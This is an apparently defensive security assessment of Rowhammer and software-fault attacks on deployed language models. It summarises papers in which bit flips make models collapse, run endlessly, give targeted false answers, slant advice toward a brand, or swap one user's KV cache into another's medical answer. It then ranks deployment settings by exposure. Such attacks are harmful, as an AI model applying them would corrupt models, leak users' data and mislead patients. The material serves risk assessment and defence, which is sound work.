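An attacker with a working copy of the model can compute gradients, try thousands of changes in private, and design a backdoor that doesn't change ordinary answers. *Invisible Hands* and similar papers set out to replace these methods. The attacker can then write the result to the card if they still have access and the operator hasn't changed the model in the meantime.

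A strictly grey-box attacker can flip bits in the hospital's weights but can't read them. GPUHammer assumes an attacker with these limits, and any defence that protects page tables without preventing flips elsewhere would impose the same limits. An attacker with too little time to copy and study the weights might have to rely on a list of targets prepared in advance. These cases are real enough to plan for, but an assessor who considers only them will underestimate what a co-tenant on a vulnerable card can do.

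The copying is also a serious harm in itself, because GPU memory holds both a model that the hospital trained on patient records and a KV cache computed from what the doctors have just typed. If the hospital finds evidence of a page-table attack, it has to treat the attack as possible data theft as well as possible model corruption.

### Cards with HBM, and other cards without flips

All the successful GPU attacks above were on GDDR6 cards from the Ampere generation, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. The evidence on HBM is mainly failed attempts to flip bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested an A100 with HBM2e in a cloud and found no flips. Lin and colleagues wrote in *GPUBreach* that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server cards with HBM2 or HBM3. The stronger GPUThor method also produced no flips on an A30, which has HBM2.

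HBM chips are not immune to Rowhammer, however. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that HBM2 has the weakness, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on HBM2 chips. But nobody in these papers has flipped bits in HBM from an ordinary program on a working GPU, which is harder than doing it under test conditions because the attacker has to get past the card's caches and countermeasures.

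The H100's HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chips themselves, which Lin and colleagues expect to hide single flips. They warn that several simultaneous flips might still get through, as has happened in ordinary server memory. Cards from the A100 onwards can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so one customer's crash need not take down the others. This containment makes denial of service harder but doesn't help with errors the hardware fails to detect.

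A hospital has reason to be cautious about these negative results. The GPUThor test covered one gigabyte of the A30's memory and used attack methods designed for GDDR6. On the A6000, the number of known flips rose from eight, in four banks, to more than 57,000 in a little over a year. Lin and colleagues read NVIDIA's security notice as suggesting that cards from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected, and Hopper includes the H100. For now, HBM is a good reason to rate the risk of Rowhammer on the card as low, but a single new paper could change that rating.

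Knowing that a card uses GDDR6 isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, either. The same GPUThor tests found no flips on an A10, an L4, an L40, a laptop RTX 3080 or several Ada workstation cards, even though the A10 has the same underlying GPU design as the vulnerable A6000. The difference could be due to the memory chips or their countermeasures, or to attack methods that don't yet suit those cards. An assessor therefore needs the exact name of the card, and should treat "no flips found" as provisional because later attacks might succeed.

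### Weights in the server's own memory

Rowhammer can also flip bits in any copies of the hospital's weights in host memory. Ordinary server memory has a longer and worse record of Rowhammer vulnerability than GPU memory, and several attacks, including Groan, relied on that vulnerability.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory is standard in servers, but attacks have got past it. Lin and colleagues list examples in three generations of memory: DDR3 in 2019, DDR4 servers in 2025 and DDR5 in 2026. Attacks have also crossed from one customer to another. Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on Rowhammer attacks between virtual machines on the same server.

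Renting a whole GPU doesn't protect these copies if other customers share the server. Damage to a copy would affect the model's answers only once the serving program next loaded it, which could be weeks later or never. *PRowhammer* (2026), a newer paper that Lin and colleagues also cite, studies bit flips that spread from the CPU's side to the GPU. Reserving the entire server would remove the other customers, but it wouldn't protect against a compromised program of the hospital's own.

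An attacker can also use the GPU to gain root on the host, which gives them control of its memory, its disks and the serving program. They could then alter the weight file itself, and the corruption would survive every restart. For a hospital that plans to recover by reloading from disk, this is worse than flipped bits on the card, because it would reload the corrupted weights.

### Routes that need no hardware fault

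Rowhammer is an unusual way to change memory. Ordinary software flaws can also change it, whatever kind of memory the card has.

Containers share the operating system of the machine they run on. If a co-tenant's program can break out of its container and gain root, it can read and change what other customers' programs hold in memory. Such an escape requires a flaw in the container software, the operating system or a driver. GPUBreach exploited flaws of this kind in NVIDIA's driver, which used values without checking them. A software update can remove these flaws, but not the weak memory cells.

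A flaw in the serving software could be worse, because it might let in people who have no code on the machine. Serving programs take in text, images and files from strangers. If a bug in one of them lets an API user run code through a malicious input, that user gains the same powers as the program that holds the weights. Code on the GPU can have such bugs too. Lin and colleagues cite *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (2024), in which attackers could use memory errors in GPU programs to take control of those programs and tamper with machine-learning models.

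Insiders don't need to exploit a flaw, because an administrator at the cloud provider or the serving operator may be able to pause the program, edit its memory or load a different file. The hospital's own engineers may have similar access. ECC and separate memory partitions do not stop someone whose job includes changing what is in the machine.

Most of these people can both read and write the weights, so they are white-box attackers too. At a typical hospital, I expect stolen passwords and unpatched software are more likely than Rowhammer to lead to a corrupted model.

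### Attacks outside research

None of the five GPU papers reports that criminals or governments have used Rowhammer against anyone's model. The GDDRHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor experiments used the researchers' own cards or rented machines that they controlled, and the researchers told NVIDIA before publishing. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring because a restart usually erases the evidence.

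The effort needed is also falling. The code for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is public, and the code for GPUThor has been promised. An attacker who once had to work out the inner layout of an undocumented memory chip can now start from a working example, at least on the cards the researchers tested.

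## What corrupted weights can do to a service

The harm a corrupted model does depends largely on how long it runs before anybody notices. Suppose the hospital's doctors send their assistant 1,000 questions a day. If every answer turns to gibberish and an engineer takes the service down after ten minutes, the doctors lose about seven answers, none of which they would have acted on. If the assistant is wrong about only one drug, and that drug comes up twice a day, it could give 120 plausible but wrong answers in two months.

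### Answers that collapse

A collapse in output quality is the easiest harm to cause and to notice. *TFL*, a paper on a less noticeable attack, compares earlier attacks on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights. One or two bit flips by the SBFA method, or 50 by GenBFA, reduced the models' scores to zero or near zero on almost every test of reading, school mathematics and trivia. The paper describes the text produced by such attacks as nonsensical, so the first doctor to read an answer would report it.

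SilentStriker is a little harder to notice because it is designed to keep the text natural. In the same comparison, its 50 flips cut accuracy to 13% or less. Nothing in the wording would prompt a doctor to check an answer, but almost every answer would be wrong, so the first doctor to check one would probably discover the problem.

Collapse is also the harm with the best grey-box evidence. *Invisible Hands* caused it without using the victim's gradients, though on the same public models it had searched. GPUHammer caused it in image classifiers with real bit flips on a shared GPU.

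### Answers that never end

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. If that token becomes very unlikely, the model keeps writing until it reaches the operator's length limit, and the extra text costs money. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bit flips that have this effect. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, mainly in 8-bit form. One to four flips made 90% to 100% of answers to 100 everyday instructions run to the 2,048-token limit.

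In Llama 3 8B, one bit flip raised the average answer from 260 tokens to 2,048. A customer who pays by the output token would pay about eight times as much per answer. A hospital that rents a GPU by the hour would get roughly an eighth as many answers from it, and its doctors would wait longer for each one. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on specially written prompts, so the attacker paid for the long answers, but a bit flip shifts that cost to everyone who uses the model.

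The text stays fluent because the flips lower only the end token's score. If a model gives token *i* the score *l*ᵢ, the odds between any two tokens are

P(i) / P(j) = e^(lᵢ − lⱼ),

and these odds don't change unless one of the two scores does. Say that after a complete sentence the end token has a probability of 60%, "It" has 30% and "The" has 10%. With the end token almost ruled out, "It" rises to 75% and "The" to 25%, which is still three to one. The model starts another perfectly normal sentence, even though it has already answered the question.

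Yan and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the attacked models' answers remain readable and grammatical. But their measures of readability and grammar don't account for repetition, which is common in their own examples. Asked for the capital of France, one model named Paris, described the city and then repeated the same few sentences until it reached the limit. Another produced an endless series of good wishes. A doctor using such a model would notice the repetition on the first day, but might well blame a software bug. Some of the overlong answers also revealed hidden instructions that an operator would want to keep private.

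The attacker in *BitHydra* has the exact weights, and the researchers report no flips in real memory. But one of their defence tests comes close to a grey-box experiment. They fine-tuned three of the models with LoRA add-ons, and 81% to 94% of answers still ran to the length limit. They appear to have reused flips found before the fine-tuning. If so, a light fine-tune like the hospital's would give little protection against this harm. The add-ons may have left the attacked weights unchanged, so the result is much weaker evidence of what would happen if an owner retrained every weight.

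In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the same harm in mixture-of-experts models, which choose among parts called experts for each token. They found that some experts are much more active when an answer is about to end, and looked for flips that stop the model from choosing them. This attack also needs the exact weights. On four models with about 16 to 47 billion weights, it used three flips for each of 2 to 40 experts, or 6 to 120 flips in total.

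The paper's headline figure, an average increase in output of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand in software rather than from flipping bits. The effects of the bit flips varied widely. Six flips in Mixtral lengthened its summaries of chats by 1%, while 18 in a DeepSeek model lengthened its verdicts on film reviews by about 87,000%. The second figure is so large partly because the task calls for short answers. A one-word verdict that runs to the 1,024-token limit grows by about 100,000%. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the reviews also fell from 92% to 2%, so the flips came closer to breaking the model than to quietly raising the cost of running it.

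The results for Mixtral show how an attack could be harder to notice. The six flips tripled the length of its answers when it sorted news stories by topic, but its accuracy stayed at 84%. But the same flips made its chat summaries much worse, so an owner who tested several tasks would probably have noticed. Lin and colleagues state that they did not flip bits on a live system. An attacker who relied on Rowhammer alone would struggle to make even six chosen flips, while one who had taken over the GPU's page tables could make all 120.

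### Wrong answers to chosen questions

*TFL* describes an attack that makes a model answer particular questions falsely while leaving the rest of its behaviour roughly intact. The paper targets two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. Between 3 and 14 bit flips made each of three models give plausible false answers to both, such as John Adams and Mount Chimborazo.

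The number of flips needed depended heavily on the false answer. In Qwen3-8B, a single flip changed the answer from George Washington to William Henry Harrison, a later president. Making it answer "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese first name, took eight flips, and making it give unrelated answers to both questions took 32. The unattacked model already gave Harrison's name a relatively high score, so the attack had less to change. By the same logic, it should be easier to make the hospital's assistant confuse a drug with a similar one than to make it recommend something absurd, and a doctor would be less likely to catch the mistake.

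The paper says that side effects were minimal, but its own tables suggest they were considerable. In 8-bit form, the three models scored 61% to 71% on trivia after PrisonBreak's 50 flips, and 36% to 52% after the targeted attack. The paper doesn't give the unattacked models' scores, but they were presumably at least as high as the scores after PrisonBreak, so the targeted attack seems to have lowered each model's score by about 20 points or more. A hospital that regularly tested its live model on factual questions would have a good chance of noticing a drop of that size, even if it never asked about the drug in question.

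Success is also hard to judge from two questions. The paper measures it on the same questions that guided the search, each worded only one way, so a doctor who phrased a question differently might still get the right answer.

*BlockJack* lists TFL among the attacks that researchers have carried out with physical Rowhammer. The TFL paper describes a Rowhammer set-up on a desktop computer and counts about 5.5 million bits that could flip, but it doesn't report how often the chosen bits in a model flipped. That computer had 8 gigabytes of memory, half of what an 8-billion-weight model takes up at 16 bits per weight. The evidence for TFL's search for which bits to flip is therefore better than the evidence for the complete attack.

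### Slanted advice

Biased answers are the hardest of these harms to notice because they may contain no false statements. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (July 2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues tried to make models favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi and, in a separate experiment, cast doubt on climate science. They used three models with 3 to 14 billion weights and assumed that an attacker identifies an open model by asking it a few questions, then downloads its exact weights. The smallest model needed 12 bit flips.

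A sentiment classifier, a program that rates how favourable a text is, scored each answer from −1 to 1. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as shifted if its score moved by more than 0.2 in the direction they wanted. On 78 test prompts, the attack shifted 59.0% to 84.6% of answers, depending on the model and the topic. Without an attack, 9.0% to 15.4% moved that far because the models' answers vary from one run to the next. Twelve random flips shifted only slightly more answers than no flips.

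Before the attack, one model described the choice between Coca-Cola and Pepsi as a matter of taste. Afterwards, it called Coca-Cola "fantastic and delicious" and stated that Pepsi had no environmental strategy, although it had previously described both companies as having one. Outside the chosen topic, the smallest model behaved almost exactly as before. Its scores for 14 other brands moved by an average of 0.021, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well.

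In the hospital, the equivalent would be an assistant that consistently preferred one manufacturer's drug. A doctor couldn't detect the attack from a single answer, because the drug would be reasonable and the assistant would give reasons for choosing it. To detect it, somebody would have to ask a clean copy of the model the same questions and compare many answers.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The same classifier appears to have guided the search and scored the results, so some of the measured shift may reflect quirks of the classifier that a human reader wouldn't notice. The paper also doesn't describe any bit flips in real memory.

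### Does a quieter attack need more knowledge?

| Harm | Attack | What the attacker had | Flips | Models | Flips in real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Invisible Hands | A public model of the same architecture | 1–24 | Six, 7–13 billion weights | No |
| Endless answers | BitHydra | Exact weights | 1–4 | Ten, 1.5–16 billion | No |
| Endless answers from mixture-of-experts models | Groundhog | Exact weights | 6–120 | Four, 16–47 billion | No |
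| False answers to chosen questions | TFL | Exact weights | 3–14 for plausible answers | Three, 8–14 billion | Set-up described, no success rate |
| Slanted advice | Flipping Minds | Exact weights | 12 on the smallest model | Three, 3–14 billion | No |

The table suggests that an attacker has to know more to cause harm that is harder to notice. If this were always true, the hospital could keep its weights private and worry mainly about failures that its doctors would report within minutes.

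Many different bit flips can make a model collapse, but an attacker who wants a quiet change needs flips that alter the chosen answers and leave the others alone. To check that the other answers are unchanged, the attacker has to run the altered model on other questions, which requires a copy that behaves like the victim model.

The search in *TFL* normally rejects flips that hurt the model's performance on unrelated material. *TFL* also tested the search without this check, across all the layers of the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The attack used its whole budget of 50 flips without producing the false answers, and the model scored 4% in school mathematics, compared with 62% when the check was in place. An attacker whose copy differs from the victim's model can still run the check, but OneFlip's results on retrained classifiers suggest that the result becomes less reliable.

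However, the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it records what researchers assumed an attacker would have, not the minimum an attacker would need. Apart from BitHydra's fine-tuning test, none of the four white-box papers reports applying its flips to a model with different weights, so we don't know whether TFL would fail against a lightly fine-tuned copy. Published work also reports that bit flips that weaken a model's safety training kept much of their effect on a closely related model.

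For weights, then, the rule is a plausible tendency. Nobody has shown that a grey-box attacker can make a language model give false answers to chosen questions or slanted advice. If an owner's weights have moved far from any public model, an assessor can reasonably rate these outcomes as less likely than a collapse. The hospital's weights are probably still close to a public model. An attacker who can read the GPU's memory can copy the exact weights, and the rule then no longer helps.

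### One user's words in another's answer

A model's answer also depends on other data in memory, and the rule doesn't hold when an attacker targets that data instead of the weights. Programs such as vLLM divide the KV cache into blocks and keep a table recording which blocks belong to which request. If an entry in that table changes to another valid block number, the model reads part of someone else's conversation as part of the current one. In *BlockJack*, released in November 2026, Wang and colleagues explore what an attacker could do with such an error.

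If the corrupted entry belongs to the attacker's request, the attacker can learn what another user wrote. In the researchers' example, one person asks about stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asks about flu. After the fault, the reply to the attacker opens with sympathy about lung cancer. One wrong entry exposed the other user's text in all seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion weights.

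If the entry belongs to the victim's request, the attacker's text affects the victim's answer. In one example, a patient describes crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats, while the attacker has asked about mild chest pain after food and stress. The unaltered model's reply advises the patient to seek help immediately. When the model processes the attacker's symptoms in place of the patient's, the reply is about acid reflux and muscle strain. It still concerns chest pain, so the patient has little reason to suspect anything.

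To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from real messages to an online medical service. They counted how often the altered reply recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the patient's question. The share ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%, depending on which model answered and which of five other language models judged the replies. The judges disagreed a lot. One gave a model 5.2% and another gave the same model 31.9%, so the low end isn't firm. Doctors' ratings would have been more convincing, but even the lowest figure means that about one patient in 20 would get advice that wasn't urgent enough after a successful fault.

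The attack works best when the attacker writes about the same complaint as the victim but describes a much milder case. Writing about a different complaint hardly changed how often the advice became less urgent, but it made the replies fit the patient's question less well. A service that handles only one kind of problem, such as heart symptoms, would therefore make a good target.

The attacker doesn't need the weights because the table contains ordinary block numbers with a publicly known meaning. An attacker who targets weights has to find the few that matter, whereas every table entry in use determines what some request reads. The attacker also steers the answer with plain text, which the model turns into advice. They do need to know the serving program's settings, have an account on the service and be able to cause a fault in the memory that holds the table.

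To choose the victim, an attacker must also predict which block numbers the program will assign. The order is predictable in a freshly started service but becomes hard to predict after long use, when a fault may expose or alter some other user's request, or do nothing useful. The hospital's assistant serves only its own doctors, so an outsider without an account couldn't plant a mild case of chest pain. But an undirected fault could still mix up two doctors' requests and put one patient's symptoms into the advice about another.

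The percentages above come from faults the researchers simulated in software. They also caused real bit flips in ordinary DDR4 memory while a one-billion-weight model ran on the CPU. In ten attempts of up to 90 minutes each, they altered another user's answer eight times. In another ten, they leaked another user's text three times. They used privileged software to put the table where a bit could flip and paused the server while they did it, help that a real attacker would lack. They didn't try the attack in GPU memory. Still, vLLM's maintainers confirmed the problem as a vulnerability in September 2026, five months after declining a report about corrupted cache contents as implausible.

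### Faults in cached text and serving code

That declined report concerned the cached values themselves. Many services begin every request with the same hidden instructions, and vLLM can process them once and share the cached result across requests. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* measured what happens when one bit of this shared copy flips. The researchers picked the cached values at random, so an attacker would not need to know the weights. They simulated the flips in software on one model, Qwen3-8B.

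| Task | Correct answers that changed | Changed answers that became wrong | All correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 13% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Trivia | 0.5% | 59% | 0.3% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

These figures are for flips that alter a value moderately. Flipping the top exponent bit sometimes made the output incoherent, which would reveal the fault. Part of the damage in the last row is ordinary variation, because even without a flip, 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers became wrong when the server grouped requests differently.

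The wrong answers looked like the model's usual mistakes and came mostly on questions it sometimes got wrong anyway. In another test, the shared instructions told the model to refuse medical questions. After 11 of the 30 flips, it politely refused but then made a medical claim, though only on two of the 89 requests. An attacker who knows almost nothing can therefore cause harm that is very hard to notice, but has almost no control over who gets a wrong answer or what it says.

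Attackers can also target the program code that runs the model. To save time, many services use a compiler that prepares parts of the computation in advance, and code on the CPU then selects which prepared version the GPU should run. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for single-bit faults that would reverse one of these selections. The attacker has to study PyTorch, the widely used open-source software that contains the compiler, but doesn't need the model's weights or architecture. Several of the faults worked on more than one model because different models use the same code.

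The researchers carried out this attack on four models running on GPUs, using real Rowhammer flips in the server's ordinary memory. Depending on the bit, one flip either produced gibberish or left the answers correct but made them 97 to 125 times slower. With a 97-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes. Doctors would notice that delay, but the service would still pass a test that checked only the answers. When the researchers tried a wider set of code faults, some only doubled the response time, which a busy hospital could easily attribute to heavy use.

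As with GPUBreach's change to NVIDIA's code, comparing the weights with a trusted copy would find nothing wrong.

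## Which deployments are most exposed

The hospital could run the same fine-tuned model in several places, and its exposure would range from serious to negligible. Five conditions account for most of the difference:

- The attacker knows which public model the hospital started from.
- Strangers can run code on the same hardware.
- Researchers have flipped bits in that kind of memory.
- The protections are off.
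- The weights stay in memory for a long time and serve many people.

These conditions don't matter equally. A Rowhammer attack needs both a stranger's code running on the hardware and memory with weak cells. Protections mostly change how long an attack takes. Knowing the base model matters a lot to an attacker who can flip only a few bits, but much less to one who can take over the GPU's page tables, because that attacker can copy the weights. The last condition mainly affects how much harm a successful attack does.

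The table ranks deployments by how easily a stranger could corrupt the weights or the code that runs them. The ratings are judgements and exclude attacks by insiders or with stolen passwords, which could affect any deployment in the table.

| Rank | Setting | Exposure | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several customers' containers on one time-shared or MPS-shared GDDR6 card | High on an RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 | Strangers run code next to weak memory, sometimes with ECC off | High for those four cards, low for other GDDR6 cards |
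| 2 | Platforms that run customers' own code beside hosted models | High if the code shares a vulnerable card, moderate if it shares only the server | The models stay loaded, and their weights are often public | Low, because outsiders rarely see where the code runs |
| 3 | Notebook and serverless GPU services | Moderate, or high on a vulnerable card | Users run any code they like, but the weights are often short-lived | Low to moderate |
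| 4 | CPU inference on shared hosts | Moderate | Server memory has a long record of Rowhammer attacks, but ECC is normally on | Low |
| 5 | Virtual machines with a fraction of a GDDR card | Low to moderate | Strangers share the card, but researchers found no flips on the models tested | Low |
| 6 | Hardware partitions (MIG) on HBM accelerators | Low | Each partition has its own path to memory, and nobody has shown a working attack on HBM | Moderate |
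| 7 | Renting a whole GPU | Very low on the card, low on the server | No other customer's code runs on the card | High for the card, moderate for the server |
| 8 | Closed models behind an API on the provider's own machines | Very low | Users send only text, and the weights are private | Moderate, because outsiders cannot inspect the machines |

The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain than the middle, where one new paper could easily change the order. After GPUThor, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers from universities and laboratories, told its members to give priority to shared GPU systems, GDDR6 cards, and machines on which users can run any GPU program. This advice fits the ranking, since the setting at the top of the table has all three features.

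### Strangers on one card

Customers of the largest clouds don't usually share a GPU with other customers through time-slicing, because the instructions from AWS and Google Cloud are for dividing GPUs within a customer's own cluster. The risk comes from companies that rent out one cluster to several customers. A hospital might buy from such a company without realising it, because it sees only a container with a GPU attached.

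Whether two customers can share a GPU in such a cluster depends partly on the software that allocates GPUs. AWS describes two options. NVIDIA's device plugin presents each GPU as several slots, and the cluster can put any container into a free one. A newer driver lets containers share a GPU only if they are in the same namespace, a division that clusters often use to separate teams or customers. An operator who used the newer driver and gave every customer a separate namespace would keep them from sharing a GPU. But time-slicing through that driver is still an early feature and off by default, so the device plugin is probably much more common.

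Comparing the number of GPUs a machine offers with the number physically in it is a safer test for time-slicing than relying on the "-SHARED" label alone. In NVIDIA's example, a machine with four cards offers 16. The label can be missing because, according to NVIDIA, an administrator can change one naming option to remove it from the card's product name and put ".shared" in the resource name instead.

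A neighbour on a time-sliced GPU could also crash the hospital's assistant without flipping any bits. AWS warns that one container can use up memory that the others need. NVIDIA's monitoring software can't attribute use of a time-sliced GPU to individual containers, so the operator might not be able to work out whose program was responsible.

### ECC on rented cards

*GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. It doesn't name the providers, to protect their customers. *GPUThor*, also by Lin and colleagues, reports that one provider's A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards came with no option to turn ECC on. The researchers notified that provider.

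Other companies leave the choice to the customer. Hyperstack's *ECC on NVIDIA H100 PCIe VMs* explains how renters of its H100 machines can turn ECC on or off. Having the option is better than not having it, but an earlier engineer at the hospital could have turned ECC off to save memory and told nobody. These few cases don't reveal how common each practice is, but they show that a card can support ECC without having it on.

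The memory saved by leaving ECC off can be tempting on a small card. An RTX A4500 has 20 gigabytes of memory, and ECC would take about 1.25 gigabytes. The hospital's 8-billion-weight model needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so ECC would cut the space left for the KV cache from 4 gigabytes to 2.75. With ECC on, the assistant could hold almost a third less text in memory at once and might serve fewer doctors at a time.

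The missing ECC option also limits the evidence, because the researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000 they owned. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly states that the attack gains root on four workstation cards with ECC enabled. The researchers estimate that an attack on the A5000 would cause a detected error about every 20 minutes, compared with one an hour on the A6000, but nobody has published a test. The release of the attack code, which The Next Web dated to 15 November 2026, would make the cards at the top of the ranking easier to attack.

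### Fractions sold as virtual machines

The large clouds have also started to sell parts of a GPU directly. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) introduced the company's first partitioned GPU machines, the smallest of which has an eighth of an L4 and 3 gigabytes of GPU memory. Microsoft Azure's *Choose the right size for your workload with NVads A10 v5* offers a sixth of an A10. Google Cloud has begun to rent out fractions of the 96-gigabyte RTX PRO 6000, according to Strzelczyk, in *G4 Fractional VMs are now available on Google Cloud!*

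The hospital's model would not fit in the smallest of these, because it needs about 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, before counting the KV cache. Half an L4 would hold an 8-bit version, but any other customer could then be using the other half.

Microsoft Azure says the boundary between its virtual machines is strong and backed by hardware. OrinThomas (2025), writing on Microsoft's community site about the same technique in Windows Server, explains that each virtual machine can access only its own fraction of the card. That limit is useful, but Rowhammer changes memory the attacker can't access, so an assessor also needs to ask the provider whether two customers' data can occupy neighbouring memory rows.

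The better reason for a fairly low rating is that GPUThor found no flips on an A10 or an L4. The rest of these systems may be less robust than the memory. Lin and colleagues simulated bit flips on an L4 and then successfully ran the last stage of *GPUBreach*, which moves from the GPU to the host. If someone could flip real bits on that card, much of the remaining attack would already exist, although the published method of taking over page tables doesn't work when several virtual GPUs time-share one card.

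### Services that run other people's code

The people who run the most experimental code tend to get the weakest isolation, because it makes economic sense to have them share a GPU by time-slicing. AWS suggests time-slicing for developers who share a GPU for notebooks, which are web pages where users write and run programs. Google Cloud suggests it for groups of users who are testing or prototyping, and Red Hat presents it as a way for several users to run AI work at the same time.

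Notebook users are often colleagues, perhaps research students at the hospital, but they install software packages from the internet, and anyone who steals a student's password can run whatever the student could. The weights in a notebook usually serve one person and disappear when the session ends, so corrupting them does little harm. The risk rises if somebody runs the doctors' assistant on the same GPU as the notebooks, which is an easy mistake to make because both leave a GPU idle for much of the day.

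On a serverless service, the other users are strangers from the start. Frequently reloading the weights limits how long corruption lasts but doesn't reliably prevent an attack, since GPUThor needs only about a minute on some cards. Exposure depends mostly on whether the platform runs two customers on a card at the same time or gives each of them the whole card in turn. If customers take turns and the platform clears the memory in between, a stranger's code never runs while the hospital's weights are in the card's memory.

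Platforms that host models and also run customers' own containers rank higher because the hosted models stay loaded and serve all users. Many of those models are public, and the platform advertises them by name, so an attacker can download the exact weights. The exposure depends on where the customers' containers run. A container on the same GDDR6 card as the model is as dangerous as any other co-tenant. One on a different card in the same server can threaten only what is in host memory, unless its owner gains control of the host. A platform that keeps customers' code on separate servers has removed most of the problem and should be able to tell the hospital so.

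### Partitions and whole cards

An accelerator with HBM has enough memory to be split into several partitions that can each hold a small language model. NVIDIA gives the example of a GB200 divided into seven partitions of 23 gigabytes. Each of these would hold the hospital's model at 16 bits. AWS's *Using GPU partitions in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes the same kind of partitioning on Amazon's cloud.

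Partitioned HBM gets a low rating because the neighbours have their own routes to memory and because nobody has flipped bits in HBM from an ordinary program on a working card. The rating is uncertain, though. Lin and colleagues did not test MIG, and the memory feature that GPUBreach relies on is available under it. They also cite a 2023 paper that challenges MIG's isolation by exploiting the circuitry that translates memory addresses. That paper is about covert channels, which let two programs secretly exchange signals, and sending a signal is much easier than changing someone else's weights.

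Partitions can also change over the course of a day. NVIDIA suggests running seven small ones in the daytime for inference and merging them into one at night for training. An assessor who checks the layout during the day should also ask whether the assistant runs at night, and on what partition.

Renting a whole GPU avoids these questions. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances* describes giving GPUs to customers in "pass-through" mode, in which the virtual machine controls the card directly. OrinThomas notes that no other virtual machine can use the card at the same time. The card's driver also runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so a customer who used GPUBreach on their own card would gain root on a machine they already control. They would need another flaw to escape it.

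This protection doesn't depend on the type of memory. A rented A6000 has just as many weak cells when the hospital is its only tenant, but no other tenant is there to exploit them. The hospital can lose this protection by running untrusted code. Lin and colleagues stress that GPUBreach also works on single-tenant machines, where the attack might come from a malicious package in the tenant's own software.

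AWS adds that its design prevents anyone, including its own staff, from accessing customers' AI workloads. If so, that reduces the risk from insiders at the provider, but not from the hospital's own administrators.

### Models that run on CPUs

Small models can run on ordinary processors, with their weights in the server's main memory. On a standard cloud virtual machine, other customers normally share that server. Server memory has a poor record against Rowhammer, but this deployment doesn't rank higher because most of the experiments weren't done on cloud servers. Many used desktop computers without ECC, whereas cloud servers normally have ECC and separate their customers with virtual machines. Researchers have got past each of these barriers, but an attacker would have to get past both on a machine they can't inspect. Confidence is low because the customer usually can't inspect the machine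 either.

A model running on a GPU can also depend on host memory, and a software update can change that dependence. Wang and colleagues report in *BlockJack* that an older part of vLLM keeps the table of KV cache blocks in host memory and copies it to the GPU as needed. The newer version, now the default for most ordinary models, keeps the table on the GPU. An attacker would need CPU Rowhammer to corrupt the table in host memory and GPU Rowhammer to corrupt it on the GPU, so an update could move the table into or out of vulnerable memory.

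### Why a prompt is not a program

A person who sends text to an API almost certainly can't flip a bit with a prompt, even though processing it causes the GPU to read memory. A Rowhammer program has to activate the same few rows many thousands of times within GDDR6's 32-millisecond refresh window, and keep the GPU's caches from serving those reads.

A language model uses memory very differently. To produce each token, the GPU goes through essentially all of the model's weights. An A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes a second, so 16 gigabytes of weights take

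16 ÷ 768 ≈ 0.021 seconds,

or 21 milliseconds. The GPU therefore reads each weight only once or twice between refreshes, whatever the prompt contains.

Even in BlockJack, where the attacker's text steers the victim's answer, Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can also run software on the same physical machine, because API access alone would not be enough.

An API user can get past this limit in two ways. The first is to exploit a flaw in the serving software that lets a malicious input run as code. The second is to use a feature of some chat services that lets the model write and run programs, so a user can ask for a program in plain English and the service will execute it. This adds little exposure if the program runs on a separate machine without access to the model's GPU, but it makes the user something close to a co-tenant if the program runs on the server that holds the weights.

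### Why more users mean more harm

Adding users to a model doesn't make its weights easier to corrupt. Serving programs group requests and process them together, so one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of dozens of users. The memory has the same weak cells as before, and the number of outsiders who can run code on the machine hasn't changed. What grows is the number of people who receive a wrong answer if an attack succeeds. (A popular service may also attract more attackers, but it doesn't make their task any easier.)

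Spreading the users over several copies changes the size of an incident more than the expected harm. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others. With one copy, there is a 1% chance that every user is affected. With ten copies, the chance that at least one becomes corrupted is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

but an incident will usually affect about a tenth of the users. The expected share of users affected is 1% in both cases. The copies may not be independent in practice, because an attacker who succeeds once can try the same method on the rest.

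### Three assessments

The table applies the same questions to the hospital's 8-billion-weight model in two places, and to a closed frontier model.

| Question | Hospital's model on a time-shared A6000 | Same model on a dedicated HBM instance | Closed frontier model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker know the base model? | Probably | Probably | No, and there is usually no public base |
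| Can strangers run code on the hardware? | Yes, on the card | Not on the card, perhaps on the server | No, if users send only text |
| Has anyone flipped bits in this memory? | Yes | Not from an ordinary program | Not if it is HBM |
| Are protections off? | Quite possibly | The hospital can check | Outsiders can't tell |
| How long do the weights stay, and for whom? | Weeks, for the hospital's doctors | Weeks, for the hospital's doctors | Unknown, for a very large number of people |
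| **Verdict** | High exposure | Low exposure | Very low exposure, very large possible harm |
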